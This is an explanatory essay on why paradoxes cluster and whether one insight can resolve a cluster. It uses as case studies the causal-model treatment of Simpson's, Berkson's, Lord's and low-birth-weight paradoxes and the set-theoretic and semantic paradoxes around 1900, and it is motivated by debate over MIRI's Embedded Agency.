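# Clusters of paradoxes and the single insight that might resolve them

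## What would it mean for one insight to resolve many paradoxes?

A paradox is an argument that leads from premises that seem true, by steps that seem valid, to a conclusion that seems unacceptable. Paradoxes tend to come in groups, and a few times a single conceptual change has resolved many of the paradoxes in a group. The usual examples are causal models in statistics, the axioms of set theory in mathematics, and statistical mechanics in the physics of heat. Some researchers hope for a similar change in the theory of agency, where several unsolved puzzles concern agents that must reason about a world they are part of. Whether that hope is reasonable depends largely on what the earlier successes consisted of, but a few loosely used terms need defining first.

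### Paradoxes and anomalies

The definition above is the traditional one in philosophy. Oms (2022), in *Some Remarks on the Notion of Paradox*, finds versions of it in Quine, Priest, Sainsbury and others, and adds that "seem" must be read in a strong sense. Anyone who rejects a premise or a step, or accepts the conclusion, gives up a strong intuition about one of the concepts involved. With a mere fallacy, by contrast, everybody assumes from the start that there is an error somewhere.

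Oms thinks the traditional definition is too narrow, and one of his examples is Curry's paradox. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then snow is white." Suppose it is true. Then what it says holds, so snow is white. This reasoning establishes the conditional, which is the sentence itself. So the sentence is true, and snow is white. The conclusion is correct, yet nobody should be able to learn the colour of snow this way. The objection is good, but it matters little here, because the same method also proves that snow is green, and a paradox with a harmless conclusion usually has a version with a bad one.

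John Norton, a philosopher of science, lists only three ways to solve a paradox in his course notes, *Paradoxes*, and invites students to ask whether the list is complete. One can show that the absurdity is only apparent, find assumptions that contradict each other, or expose a fallacy in the reasoning. The logician Roy Cook gives a similar list in *Arguments about (paradoxical) arguments* (2017), a column for Oxford University Press, but adds that some concept in the argument may be faulty. This addition matters most here because one concept can occur in many arguments. If several paradoxes depend on the same faulty concept, repairing it would bear on all of them.

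Oms similarly remarks that a paradox exists relative to how people understand its concepts, so it may disappear when that understanding changes. He cautiously suggests that this happened to Galileo's paradox, which is that there are as many square numbers as whole numbers, although most whole numbers are not squares. This still surprises students, but mathematicians who have learned to compare infinite collections no longer see a conflict in it.

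An anomaly is a fact or result that the current theory does not explain or gets wrong. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* that discovery begins when scientists recognise that something in nature contradicts what their shared theory led them to expect. A planet that strays from its predicted path is an anomaly but not a paradox, because it doesn't force anyone to doubt their own reasoning. A contradiction derived within an accepted theory is both an anomaly and a paradox.

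### A shared theme and a common root

A cluster is a set of paradoxes or anomalies that people group together because they seem related. The shared theme is the feature people see in all of them, whether or not it causes them. A common root is one mistaken assumption or missing concept that produces every member of the cluster.

Suppose all the lights in a city go out at once. Each dark lamp is a small anomaly, because its owner expected it to work. Together the lamps form a cluster, and the theme is that they failed at the same moment. Almost everyone would infer a fault in the power supply before checking the bulbs. If they are right, that fault is the common root, and one repair restores all the lights. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used a smaller version of this example, with two lamps in one room. Hofer-Szabó's *The Common Cause Principle* quotes it alongside Reichenbach's general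 rule that an improbable coincidence must have a common cause.

Most windows in the same city are also dark at three in the morning. They share a theme again, but this time there is no fault to repair, because people have switched off their own lamps and gone to bed. Hofer-Szabó discusses a purer case, from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen steadily for two centuries. Bread will then very reliably be more expensive in years when the sea is higher, though neither affects the other and they need not have a common cause. Philosophers disagree about whether this refutes Reichenbach's principle, but either way it is a reason not to infer a common cause from a shared theme alone.

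Where the probabilities are known, one can calculate how strongly a coincidence supports a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) does so for two actors who often eat together. Suppose their food is bad on one night in ten, that bad food makes each of them ill with probability 0.8, and that on other nights each falls ill with probability 0.1. The probability that the food is bad and both fall ill is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, and the probability that the food is good and both fall ill is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. If both actors are ill tonight, the chance that the food was bad is 0.064/0.073, or about 0.88. This result depends heavily on how common bad food is. If the food were bad on only one night in a thousand, the chance would be about 0.06. Nobody has figures of this kind for paradoxes, so the nearest substitute is to look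 at how past clusters turned out.

A theme can also be present where there is no paradox. Many famous paradoxes involve self-reference, including the liar ("This sentence is not true"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most of them into semantic paradoxes (about truth and meaning), set-theoretic paradoxes (about collections) and epistemic paradoxes (about knowledge). Its entry on self-reference also points out that self-reference is not enough to produce a paradox. "This sentence contains four words" refers to itself and is simply false. So self-reference cannot be the whole root of these paradoxes, and something else must separate the liar from harmless self-referential sentences.

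### Four grades of resolution

Saying that an idea "resolved" a paradox can mean any of four things, and the differences matter when we count how many paradoxes it has resolved.

An insight may *dissolve* a puzzle, which means that it shows why the puzzle arose and removes it. Norton's example is the mirror that seems to swap left and right but not up and down, although it reflects both directions in the same way. A mirror actually swaps only front and back. People think it swaps left and right because they imagine themselves turning round to face outwards, as the image does, and then compare this imagined figure with the image. They imagine turning about a vertical axis because human bodies are roughly symmetrical from left to right, and this choice of axis creates the apparent difference between left-right and up-down.

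In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that a solution must explain why people found the paradox surprising, distinguish the situations where it can arise from those where it cannot, and, where the paradox leaves people undecided, identify the right answer and prove it right. In Simpson's paradox, a treatment can help both men and women and yet seem useless for people in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reports the original figures, in which treated men recovered more often than untreated men (61 against 57 per cent) and treated women more often than untreated women (44 against 40 per cent), but the treated and untreated groups as a whole both recovered at a rate of 50 per cent. Pearl's requirement that a solution explain the surprise distinguishes dissolving a paradox from merely blocking it.

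An idea has *blocked* a puzzle if it adds a rule that forbids the puzzle. The logician Alfred Tarski dealt with the liar paradox by requiring that people discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in another, richer language. Nobody can then state the liar, because no sentence may call itself false. Čulina (2023), in *How to Conquer the Liar and Enthrone the Logical Concept of Truth*, observes that Tarski did not analyse the mechanism that produces the paradox. Čulina uses the philosopher Charles Chihara's distinction between preventing a paradox and diagnosing it. Čulina still credits Tarski's method with being very fruitful for mathematics and for science in general. But people can ask why they should obey such a rule, other than to avoid the contradiction.

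A *recast* puzzle has become a different open question. Over the years, the crew of Theseus' ship replace its planks one by one, and somebody assembles the old planks into a second ship. Continuous maintenance makes the first ship the original, and the original material makes the second one the original, though only one of them can be. Eldridge-Smith, in *Defusing a Paradox to a Hypodox*, considers what happens if one argues that neither principle is enough to settle identity. The contradiction goes away. What remains is the question of which ship is the original, with no accepted principle to answer it. Eldridge-Smith calls such an underdetermined question a hypodox and regards the step as a partial resolution at best in many cases, useful because the leftover question is easier to understand. (He distinguishes eleven possible outcomes in all. For comparing episodes from different sciences,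 four are enough.)

Finally, an idea may leave a puzzle *untouched*. Tarski's rule does not help resolve the paradox of the heap. Two grains of sand do not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so 20,564 grains do not make a heap either. This argument does not use the concept of truth, so a rule about which language can be used to talk about truth gives no reason to reject any part of it.

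As Tarski's rule shows, a grade describes how well an idea handles a particular paradox, so the same idea can earn different grades across a cluster. This report therefore grades each paradox separately in every historical case. A verdict such as "set theory solved the paradoxes" would hide how many of them it resolved. The grades are matters of judgement. Even for Simpson's paradox, whose arithmetic nobody disputes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares several accounts of why it looks paradoxical.

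### The argument from a common theme

A comment by Rob Bensinger prompted these questions about agency. Bensinger worked in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He was commenting on Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), which surveys the obstacles to a formal account of good reasoning in an embedded agent. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world and made of the same stuff. Traditional models of rational action instead put the agent outside its environment.

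Despite the essay's title, Bensinger reads it less as an essay about embeddedness than as a collection of anomalies, limitations and contradictions from across our understanding of reasoning, including how agents decide, model the world and model themselves. Embeddedness is a theme these puzzles happen to share. That theme, along with more specific links between the puzzles, suggests to him that researchers may do well to think about them together. It also suggests to him that the problems may be surprisingly tractable, meaning solvable with a realistic amount of work, because one deep enough insight into embedded reasoning might resolve many of them at once.

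The conclusion that the puzzles are tractable needs much more support than the conclusion that researchers should study them side by side. Tractability is a prediction about how hard the problems are. Studying them together is a way of working, and it could be useful even if the puzzles have separate causes, since researchers would find that out by comparing them.

Bensinger puts all this forward tentatively. He says that he is not a researcher and is watching from a distance, that Garrabrant may disagree, and that he is probably simplifying too much. MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, the closing instalment of the essay's web version, partly supports his view. It says that researchers seem to have "the wrong basic concepts" for agency, because these concepts transfer badly to the embedded setting, and it calls embedded agency "a central mystery underlying many concrete difficulties". That comes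 close to asserting a common root. It does not say that the central mystery will be easier to resolve than the difficulties, so that optimism is Bensinger's own.

### Three claims that can fail separately

The optimistic conclusion holds only if the cluster has a common root, people can find it, and finding it resolves most of the paradoxes. The city lights show how each condition can fail. Windows that are dark at three in the morning have no common fault. A real blackout may have one that the engineers can't locate. Or they may locate and repair it, but much of the city stays dark because the surge that brought down the grid also burned out the bulbs, and someone has to replace them house by house.

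People who work on agency disagree about whether the paradoxes have a common root. A commenter on *We are confused about agency*, an essay on the culture of this research field, argued that the anomalies and limitations of the reigning theory, expected utility maximisation, suggest that a much better one remains to be found, and compared the situation to physics before Einstein. (Under expected utility maximisation, a rational agent picks the action whose possible results, weighted by their probabilities, are best by its own preferences.) The essayist saw no reason to expect one elegant theory for agents with limited computing power, and thought that agency might resemble biological life, with some general principles and many separate mechanisms. On that view, different aspects of agency may need different models.

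In a further reply in the same discussion, a participant argued that a full theory of limited agents should become the theory of unlimited agents as the limits are relaxed. The essayist correctly answered that this describes what a clean theory would look like if one existed, but cannot show that one does. One participant attributed the remaining disagreement to priors, meaning what each side expected before looking at the evidence. Past clusters of paradoxes can inform those expectations, provided that the examples include more than Einstein's.

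The claim that people can find the root gets less attention, perhaps because it is easily confused with the claim that the root exists. If ten puzzles have one root, researchers need one discovery instead of ten, and each puzzle gives them a clue to it. But that discovery may well be harder than solving any one of the puzzles separately, especially if able people have already worked on several of them without finding it.

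Finding the shared root of several paradoxes is likewise not the same as resolving them. The philosopher Mario Gómez-Torrente has proposed that the paradoxes of truth, of collections and of the heap all arise because the conventions that normally fix what our words refer to cannot do so consistently in certain cases. But he treats the prospect of a unified account of the three groups as a further question, on which this diagnosis has a bearing. A proposed common solution can also work better for some paradoxes in a cluster than for others. In his doctoral thesis, *On Common Solutions to the Liar and the Sorites* (2016), Oms examined several attempts to treat the liar and the heap (or "sorites") together. He judged Jamie Tappenden's inappropriate, above all for the liar, and found it at least as problematic on the heap as an existing approach that makes no use of the liar.

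## How did causal models resolve Simpson's paradox and its relatives?

Between 1946 and 1967 statisticians described Berkson's, Simpson's and Lord's paradoxes, three patterns in data that looked impossible. Research on infant deaths added a fourth, the low-birth-weight paradox. In all four, a comparison between two groups gives a different or absurd result when researchers sort or select the cases by a third variable. Since the 1990s Pearl and others have explained these paradoxes with causal models, which add to the data an explicit account of what influences what.

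### Four patterns that seemed impossible

A much-used real case of Simpson's paradox comes from a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. In treatment A surgeons operated openly, and in treatment B they removed the stone through a small puncture in the skin. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, reprint the numbers of successes:

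| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better on both small and large stones, the only two groups in the study, yet B did better overall. So it seems that a doctor should choose A if someone has measured the stone, whatever its size, and B if nobody has. Pearl quotes the statistician Melvin Novick, who called this kind of advice ridiculous.

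Berkson's paradox, from 1946, arises when researchers study only selected cases. Two diseases can be unrelated in the population and still show a negative correlation among patients. In *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician recalls that a professor named Henschen found such a correlation between arteriosclerosis and cancer in autopsy records. It seemed to suggest that one disease protects people from the other.

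In Frederic Lord's 1967 puzzle, a university wants to know how its dining-hall food affects students, and whether it affects the sexes differently. It weighs all the students in September and again in June. One statistician finds that the average weight of each sex has not changed, and sees no evidence of a difference. Another compares girls and boys who weighed the same in September and finds that the boys gained substantially more. *Lord's Paradox Revisited* (Pearl, 2016) reprints the story. Both calculations are correct, but it is hard to see how boys can gain more than girls at every starting weight and yet gain no more than girls overall.

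In the low-birth-weight paradox, smoking during pregnancy appears to protect small babies. These babies die about a hundred times as often as others, by the figure Pearl gives, and mothers who smoke are more likely to have them. Yet among small babies, those whose mothers smoke die less often than those whose mothers don't.

### Seeing and doing

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence, and following the arrows never leads back to the same point. Suppose we want to know how a treatment X affects an outcome Y. A third variable Z is a *confounder* if it influences both X and Y (X ← Z → Y), a *mediator* if X affects Y through it (X → Z → Y), and a *collider* if X and Y both influence it (X → Z ← Y).

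Holding a confounder or mediator constant stops the association it carries between X and Y, whereas holding a collider constant creates one. Pearl illustrates the effect of a collider with two independent coins. Normally, knowing how the second coin landed doesn't help in guessing the first. But if a reliable witness reports that at least one coin shows tails, and the second shows heads, the first must show tails. The report makes the coins dependent, although neither affects the other.

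Causal models also need a notation for interventions, which ordinary probability theory lacks. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people who happened to receive x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if somebody gave x to everyone. People often call this the difference between seeing and doing. In the graph, an intervention on X removes every arrow into X, because X no longer depends on its usual causes. Novick and Dennis Lindley considered explaining Simpson's paradox in causal language in 1981, but chose not to because the concept of cause did not seem well defined.

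Experiments measure P(y | do(x)) directly. With observational data, one has to remove every association between X and Y that does not come from the effect of X. Pearl's back-door criterion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to 1993, gives a sufficient condition. It is enough to hold constant a set of variables Z if X influences none of them, directly or indirectly, and if holding them constant blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. In that case

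P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The ordinary formula for the rate that people observe is very similar:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x).

Both formulas average the same subgroup rates but weight them differently. The observed rate weights each subgroup by its share of the people who received x. The adjusted rate weights each subgroup by its share of the whole population, which would also be its share of the recipients if everyone received x.

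### The kidney stones worked through

Suppose stone size is a confounder. Doctors chose open surgery more often for large stones, which are harder to treat by either method. Size then lies on the only back-door path (treatment ← size → success), and the treatment does not affect the stone's original size, so the back-door criterion allows us to adjust for size.

Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones, so the weights are 0.51 and 0.49. The adjusted success rates are:

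A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833

B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

If every patient had received A, about 83 per cent of treatments would have succeeded, against about 78 per cent if every patient had received B. By coincidence, the raw success rates are almost exactly the same two figures with the treatments swapped. *Causal Confirmation Measures* applies the same adjustment to these data and also favours A.

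The raw totals favored B mainly because doctors used it more often on the easier cases, those with small stones. Three quarters of the patients who received A had large stones (263 of 350), but less than a quarter of those who received B did (80 of 350).

Pearl explains why the table looks impossible and not merely odd with a theorem, which he relates to an older rule of decision theory, the sure-thing principle. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup, and does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups, then it must make the outcome more likely in the whole population. This is because the probability for the population is an average of the subgroup probabilities, weighted by subgroup size. If the weights stay the same and every subgroup probability rises, the average rises too. So people are right that no treatment can be better for small stones, better for large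 stones and worse for stones in general. They go wrong when they read the bottom row of the table as what the treatments would do, because it only shows what happened to the people who received them.

For cases like this one, then, the causal model dissolves Simpson's paradox.

### When the same numbers favour B

The same numbers could describe a different study, in which doctors randomly assign patients to drug A or drug B and measure their blood pressure a month later. The "small stones" row becomes "normal pressure" and the "large stones" row becomes "high pressure". With B, 270 of 350 patients reach normal pressure, compared with only 87 of 350 with A. Blood pressure is now a mediator, because the drugs work partly by changing it.

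No arrow leads into the treatment any more, so there is no back-door path to block. The unadjusted totals are the right comparison, and B is better by 83 per cent to 78. Adjusting for blood pressure would compare the drugs as if they lowered it equally often, and so leave out B's main benefit.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any data that a confounder graph can generate could also have come from a mediator graph, so collecting more data of the same kind would not help distinguish the two. Lindley and Novick had already shown that the same figures can call for opposite decisions, using two examples reprinted in *Simpson's Paradox and Causality* by Bandyopadhyay, Greenwood and colleagues. In the first, the recovery rate is 50 per cent with a treatment and 40 per cent without it, but among both men and women it is ten points lower with the treatment. Here one should reject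 the treatment. In the second, the same figures describe the yields of a white and a black variety of plant, with tall and short plants in place of men and women. A farmer should plant the white variety, which has the higher overall yield, because the variety influences how tall the plants grow.

It is often right to adjust for variables that came before the treatment and not for those that came after it, but Pearl gives a counterexample. Suppose one hidden factor influences both Z and the treatment, and another influences both Z and the outcome. Z may well come before the treatment, but it is a collider on the path between the hidden factors, so adjusting for it creates a false association.

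The right comparison also depends on the question. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44 per cent of male and 35 per cent of female applicants to its graduate programmes, although most departments showed no significant bias against women. Dong, Cai and Zhao's *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* treats the choice of department as a mediator between sex and admission. The university totals are the right figures for someone asking how being female affected an applicant's chances overall, including through her choice of department. To find out whether admissions committees treated women differently, one should compare men and women within departments.

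Causal graphs show which comparison to make only if the graph is right, and choosing the right graph takes knowledge from outside the table. Analysts also have to notice a reversal before they can address it. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) accepts the causal explanation of Simpson's paradox but says detection still needs work, because earlier automated methods look for reversals caused by a single variable and miss those caused by several together.

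### Hospital patients and small babies

Berkson's paradox and the low-birth-weight paradox both involve colliders. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* gives a hypothetical example in which medical students look for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis when none exists. Students who read the records of 10,000 randomly chosen patients find no association. Students who use only patients of the rheumatology clinic find a negative association and conclude that gout might protect against rheumatoid arthritis.

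For example, suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 patients have gout and 1,000 have arthritis, with 100 having both, the number expected if the diseases are independent. The clinic sees everyone who has either disease, plus 810 of the 8,100 people who have neither. Among the clinic's gout patients, 100 of 1,000 have arthritis, or 10 per cent. Among its other patients, 900 of 1,710 do, or 53 per cent. The rate is higher in the second group because people without gout usually need some other reason to be in a rheumatology clinic, and arthritis is a common one.

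This resolves Berkson's paradox, but causal graphs deserve only part of the credit. Berkson had already traced the problem to different rates of hospital admission, as *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* explains. Around 1960, Henschen's critics needed only a simple numerical example in which the two diseases carried different risks of death. Causal graphs showed that this known error was a case of a general rule. Berkson's paradox should therefore count for less than Simpson's in a tally of the paradoxes that causal models resolved.

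The general rule was needed more for resolving the low-birth-weight paradox. A mother's smoking makes some babies small, but so do other things, such as birth defects and malnutrition, which can be much more dangerous. If a small baby's mother smokes, smoking is a likely reason for its size. If she doesn't, there must be another reason, and it may well be worse. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes this explanation from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele.

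In a hypothetical example with 1,000 babies of smokers and 1,000 babies of non-smokers, a birth defect makes 20 babies in each group small, and 5 of those 20 die. Smoking makes another 80 babies small, and 4 of those die. All the other babies are of normal weight and survive. Among small babies, the death rate is 5 in 20 (25 per cent) for non-smokers and 9 in 100 (9 per cent) for smokers. Smoking has killed four babies and helped none, yet the comparison among small babies makes it look protective.

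The paradox disappears because a comparison among small babies does not measure the effect of smoking. But the size of the gap in real data depends on how common and how dangerous the other causes of low birth weight are, which has to be measured. Part of a gap can remain unexplained even after the paradox is resolved. In the similar "obesity paradox", obese cancer patients seem to survive longer than others. According to *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer*, Sperrin and colleagues calculated that collider bias is too small to explain the large differences that epidemiologists report.

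### Lord's two statisticians

Lord's paradox also becomes less strange with numbers. Suppose girls weigh 60 kg on average and boys 70 kg, in both September and June. By June, each student is only 60 per cent as far from the average for their sex as they were in September. A girl who starts at 65 kg is above the girls' average and falls to 63, while a boy who starts at 65 kg is below the boys' average and rises to 67. At any given starting weight, boys end up 4 kg heavier than girls, although neither group's average has changed.

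Pearl treats starting weight as a mediator between sex and weight gain. Being male directly adds 4 kg to the gain. It also makes students start 10 kg heavier, which reduces their gain by 0.4 × 10 = 4 kg, so the total effect is zero. On this reading, both statisticians were right. The one who compared averages measured the total effect of sex, and the one who matched students by starting weight measured the direct effect.

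The answer changes if the two groups are dining rooms with different diets, as in a later version by Howard Wainer and Lisa Brown. Heavier students tend to choose one room, so starting weight is a confounder. Pearl concludes that only the statistician who matched students was right. Wainer and Brown had concluded that each statistician relied on a different untestable assumption about what students would have weighed on another diet.

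Other researchers dispute Pearl's treatment. *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (2019) agrees that starting weight is a mediator, but argues that comparing changes in weight does not generally give a meaningful causal effect outside randomised experiments. If so, the statistician who compared averages did not have the answer Pearl credits to him. The statistician Stephen Senn objects, drawing on the theory of experiments, that students in one hall share cooks and company as well as a diet, so with one hall per diet, no adjustment for starting weight can separate the effect of the diet from that of the hall. In *On the level* (2018), he illustrated why this structure matters with simulated data from 20 halls, ten for each diet. In *Addendum on Lord's Paradox* (2026), a blogger who once doubted that causal models clarify the paradox now accepts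 that one can explain it, but thinks Pearl drew the wrong graph.

Researchers disagree about whether Lord's paradox belongs in the cluster. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) group it with Simpson's in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, but Nickerson and Brown reject this. In their description, one of Lord's statisticians analyses June weight and the other analyses the change since September, whereas both halves of a Simpson table concern the same outcome. This difference matters less than it seems to, because among students with the same September weight, subtracting that weight from the June figure doesn't change the gap between boys and girls.

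Causal models remove the contradiction between the two correct calculations in Lord's paradox, but people still have to decide which effect the university wanted to know and which causal graph describes its students. Pearl grants that if there are hidden confounders, Lord may have been right to doubt that the question could ever be answered.

### Did it have to be graphs?

Donald Rubin, Paul Holland and others analyse causes without graphs. They assign each patient two potential outcomes, one under treatment A and one under B, of which doctors can observe only one. Suppose that among patients with stones of the same size, the choice of treatment is unrelated to these potential outcomes. The patients who received each treatment are then representative of all patients with stones of that size, so their success rate estimates what the rate would be if all of those patients received that treatment.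 Averaging these rates over the two sizes, with weights 0.51 and 0.49, gives 83 per cent for A and 78 for B, the same result as with graphs.

Pearl replies that researchers need some way to judge whether the assumption holds, and that graphs provide one. He points to Holland and Rubin's work on Lord's paradox, which concluded that neither statistician was right or wrong until somebody specified what would have happened on the old diet. Holland and Rubin also refused to treat sex as a cause, because nobody can assign it. This is a good argument for graphs as a working tool, but it does not show that they were the essential discovery. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) resolves a Simpson table by ordinary Bayesian inference, with the causal assumptions written into the model, and gets the same answers as Pearl's method. All three approaches explicitly distinguish what people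 observed from what would happen if somebody intervened. That distinction is the best candidate for the concept missing from all four paradoxes.

The causal resolution of Simpson's paradox took a long time to arrive. In 1899 Karl Pearson and colleagues described correlations that appear in combined data but vanish within the separate groups. Around 1920 the geneticist Sewall Wright invented path analysis, a forerunner of causal graphs. But Dong and colleagues credit Irzik and Meyer with the first analysis of Simpson's paradox along these lines, in 1987. Most of the tools had existed for over sixty years, and able statisticians had worked on the paradox for much of that time, so a cluster of paradoxes can be hard to resolve even when its members share a root.

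### Is Simpson's paradox causal at bottom?

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues think that the causal account answers the wrong question. They distinguish the questions of why the pattern seems paradoxical, what conditions produce it, and what to do about it, and they accept that causes matter for the third. To argue that causes aren't needed for the first two, they give an example with two bags of marbles. In the first bag, 90 per cent of the big marbles and 80 per cent of the small ones are red. In the second, the figures are 33 and 10 per cent. When the bags are combined, 56 per cent of the big marbles are red, compared with 70 per cent of the small ones. This is surprising, although nobody supposes that size causes colour. They think it surprises people who wrongly assume that an inequality between rates in every part must also hold in the whole.

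Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested 106 students. One question said that girls graduate at a higher rate than boys in both of a district's schools, and asked whether the same must be true of the whole district. 83 per cent of the students said yes, and only 12 per cent correctly answered that there was not enough information. When the question was purely algebraic, 57 per cent made the mistake and 29 per cent answered correctly. The algebraic result is evidence for their view, since it is hard to read causes into bare fractions. The error was more common with the story about schools, as one would expect if causal thinking adds to the confusion. But they suggest that the difference may instead arise because students who are frightened by mathematics pick "not enough information" on the algebraic question as the easy way out.

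The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this account restates the error without explaining why people expect the inequality to carry over, whereas Pearl identifies a valid principle that they could be misapplying. Dong and colleagues add that the marbles are a very unusual case. Three quarters of the marbles in one bag are small and three quarters of those in the other are big, which would happen by chance less than once in a million times. If somebody sorted the marbles by size and colour, the bag is a collider and the example involves causation. These replies make the counterexample less important in practice, but they don't refute it, because unequal weights explain the marbles without any causal concept.

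Dong and colleagues have a stronger objection, which concerns cases where causes clearly matter but confounding is absent. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. In their invented data, half of the people with low total cholesterol have heart disease, and so do half of those with high total cholesterol. But among people with low HDL, the rate is 57 per cent for those with low total cholesterol and 62 per cent for those with high. Among people with high HDL, the rates are 40 and 44 per cent. HDL is not a confounder, because it is part of total cholesterol and not a cause of it. "Raising total cholesterol" is not one definite action, and its effect depends on which kind somebody raises.

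From this and similar cases Dong and colleagues conclude that Simpson's paradox has many causes and that no single analysis covers them all. They are right about the back-door criterion, which cannot fix a badly chosen variable. The distinction between seeing and doing explains more cases, though not the marbles. It explains the cholesterol figures, for example, because they mislead only people who take them to show what an intervention would achieve.

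## Why did the paradoxes of set theory yield while the liar stayed open?

Around 1900, mathematicians and philosophers ran into a cluster of paradoxes. Some concerned sets, which are collections that mathematicians treat as single objects, and others concerned words, definitions and truth. Bertrand Russell, who discovered the most famous of them, came to believe that one mistake had produced them all. The paradoxes about sets no longer trouble most mathematicians, but the liar paradox still has no generally accepted solution.

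### Collections too big to be sets

The earliest paradox of set theory, which Cesare Burali-Forti published in 1897, concerns ordinal numbers. An ordinal measures the length of a queue, finite or infinite, in which any group of members includes one that comes first. The ordinals form such a queue, and each ordinal is the length of the part ahead of it. For example, 0, 1 and 2 are ahead of 3 and make a queue of length 3. The queue of all ordinals should therefore have an ordinal as its length too, Ω. Since Ω is an ordinal, it has a place in the queue, and the ordinals ahead of it make a queue of length Ω. But the whole queue also contains Ω, so it must be longer than Ω, which contradicts Ω being its length.

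Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, found a similar problem with the sizes of sets. He had proved that every set has more subsets than members. In a set with members a, b and c, for example, we could pair a with {a, b}, b with {c}, and c with the empty set. The members that don't belong to their own partners are b and c. The set {b, c} isn't paired with any member, because it differs from a's partner in whether it contains a, from b's in whether it contains b, and from c's in whether it contains c. The same method finds an unpaired subset in every other pairing, for infinite sets as well as finite ones. The set of all sets should therefore have more subsets than members. But it can't, because each of its subsets is a set and so is one of its members.

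Russell tried Cantor's recipe on the collection of everything in 1901. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell’s Paradox* reconstructs the step. If each set is its own partner, the recipe collects the sets that are not members of themselves, and the paradox takes three lines (∈ means "is a member of"):

1. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Then, for any set x, x ∈ R if and only if x ∉ x.
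2. R is itself a set, so x can be R. Then R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R.
3. So if R is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is.

The first line relies on *naive comprehension*, the principle that every condition determines a set of exactly the things that meet it. The paradox depends on this principle, which looks harmless because "is a teacup" surely determines the set of teacups. The same three lines also apply to a village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves, but there they simply prove that no such barber exists. That result isn't paradoxical because nobody had a reason to believe in the barber, as naive comprehension gave them for R.

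The discoverers' reactions also depended on what they already believed. Burali-Forti thought he had proved that the ordinals are not linearly ordered, not that he had found a paradox. Cantor took the same reasoning as a proof that there are too many ordinals to make a set. Gottlob Frege, who had tried to derive arithmetic from logic, was the worst affected. Russell's letter reached him in June 1902, when the second volume of this work was in press. One of the work's basic laws implied naive comprehension. In a hasty appendix, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zermelo’s Axiomatization of Set Theory* (2013) quotes, Frege admitted that this law had never seemed as obvious as the others.

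### Definitions that defeat themselves

In 1905 Jules Richard described a paradox about definitions. If we list all the decimals definable in finitely many words, we can construct a new decimal whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first decimal, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second, and so on. The new decimal is not on the list, but this description defines it in finitely many words, so it should be.

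G. G. Berry, of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, suggested a version with whole numbers. In English, the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables is 111,777 ("one hundred and eleven thousand seven hundred and seventy-seven"). But the phrase "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables" also names that number, and it has eighteen syllables.

Kurt Grelling's paradox, from 1908, is about adjectives. "Short" is a short word, but "long" is not a long one. An adjective is heterological if it does not describe itself. If "heterological" is heterological, it describes itself, so it isn't heterological. If it isn't heterological, it does not describe itself, so it is heterological.

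The liar is much older than the paradoxes of set theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic* dates its return to the centre of logic to about 1906. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had blamed the set-theoretic contradictions partly on the infinite, and Russell answered that "I am lying" produces a contradiction without any infinite collection.

### Russell's diagnosis

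In *The Theory of Logical Types*, a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell (1910) listed seven paradoxes, including Burali-Forti's, Russell's, Richard's, Berry's and the liar, and found the same fault in each. A claim about all cases of some kind seems to create a new case that both is and is not of that kind. Berry's phrase, for example, is about all names and is also a name. Richard and Poincaré had already complained of circular definitions, and Whitehead and Russell turned the complaint into the *vicious-circle principle*: "Whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection."

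Their theory of types puts this principle into practice. Individuals, which are not classes, form the lowest level, classes of individuals form the next, classes of those classes form the one after that, and so on. A class can have members only from the level below, so it makes no sense to ask whether a class is a member of itself, and nobody can define R. The ordinal of all the ordinals at one level belongs to a higher level, so it can be greater than all of them without being greater than itself.

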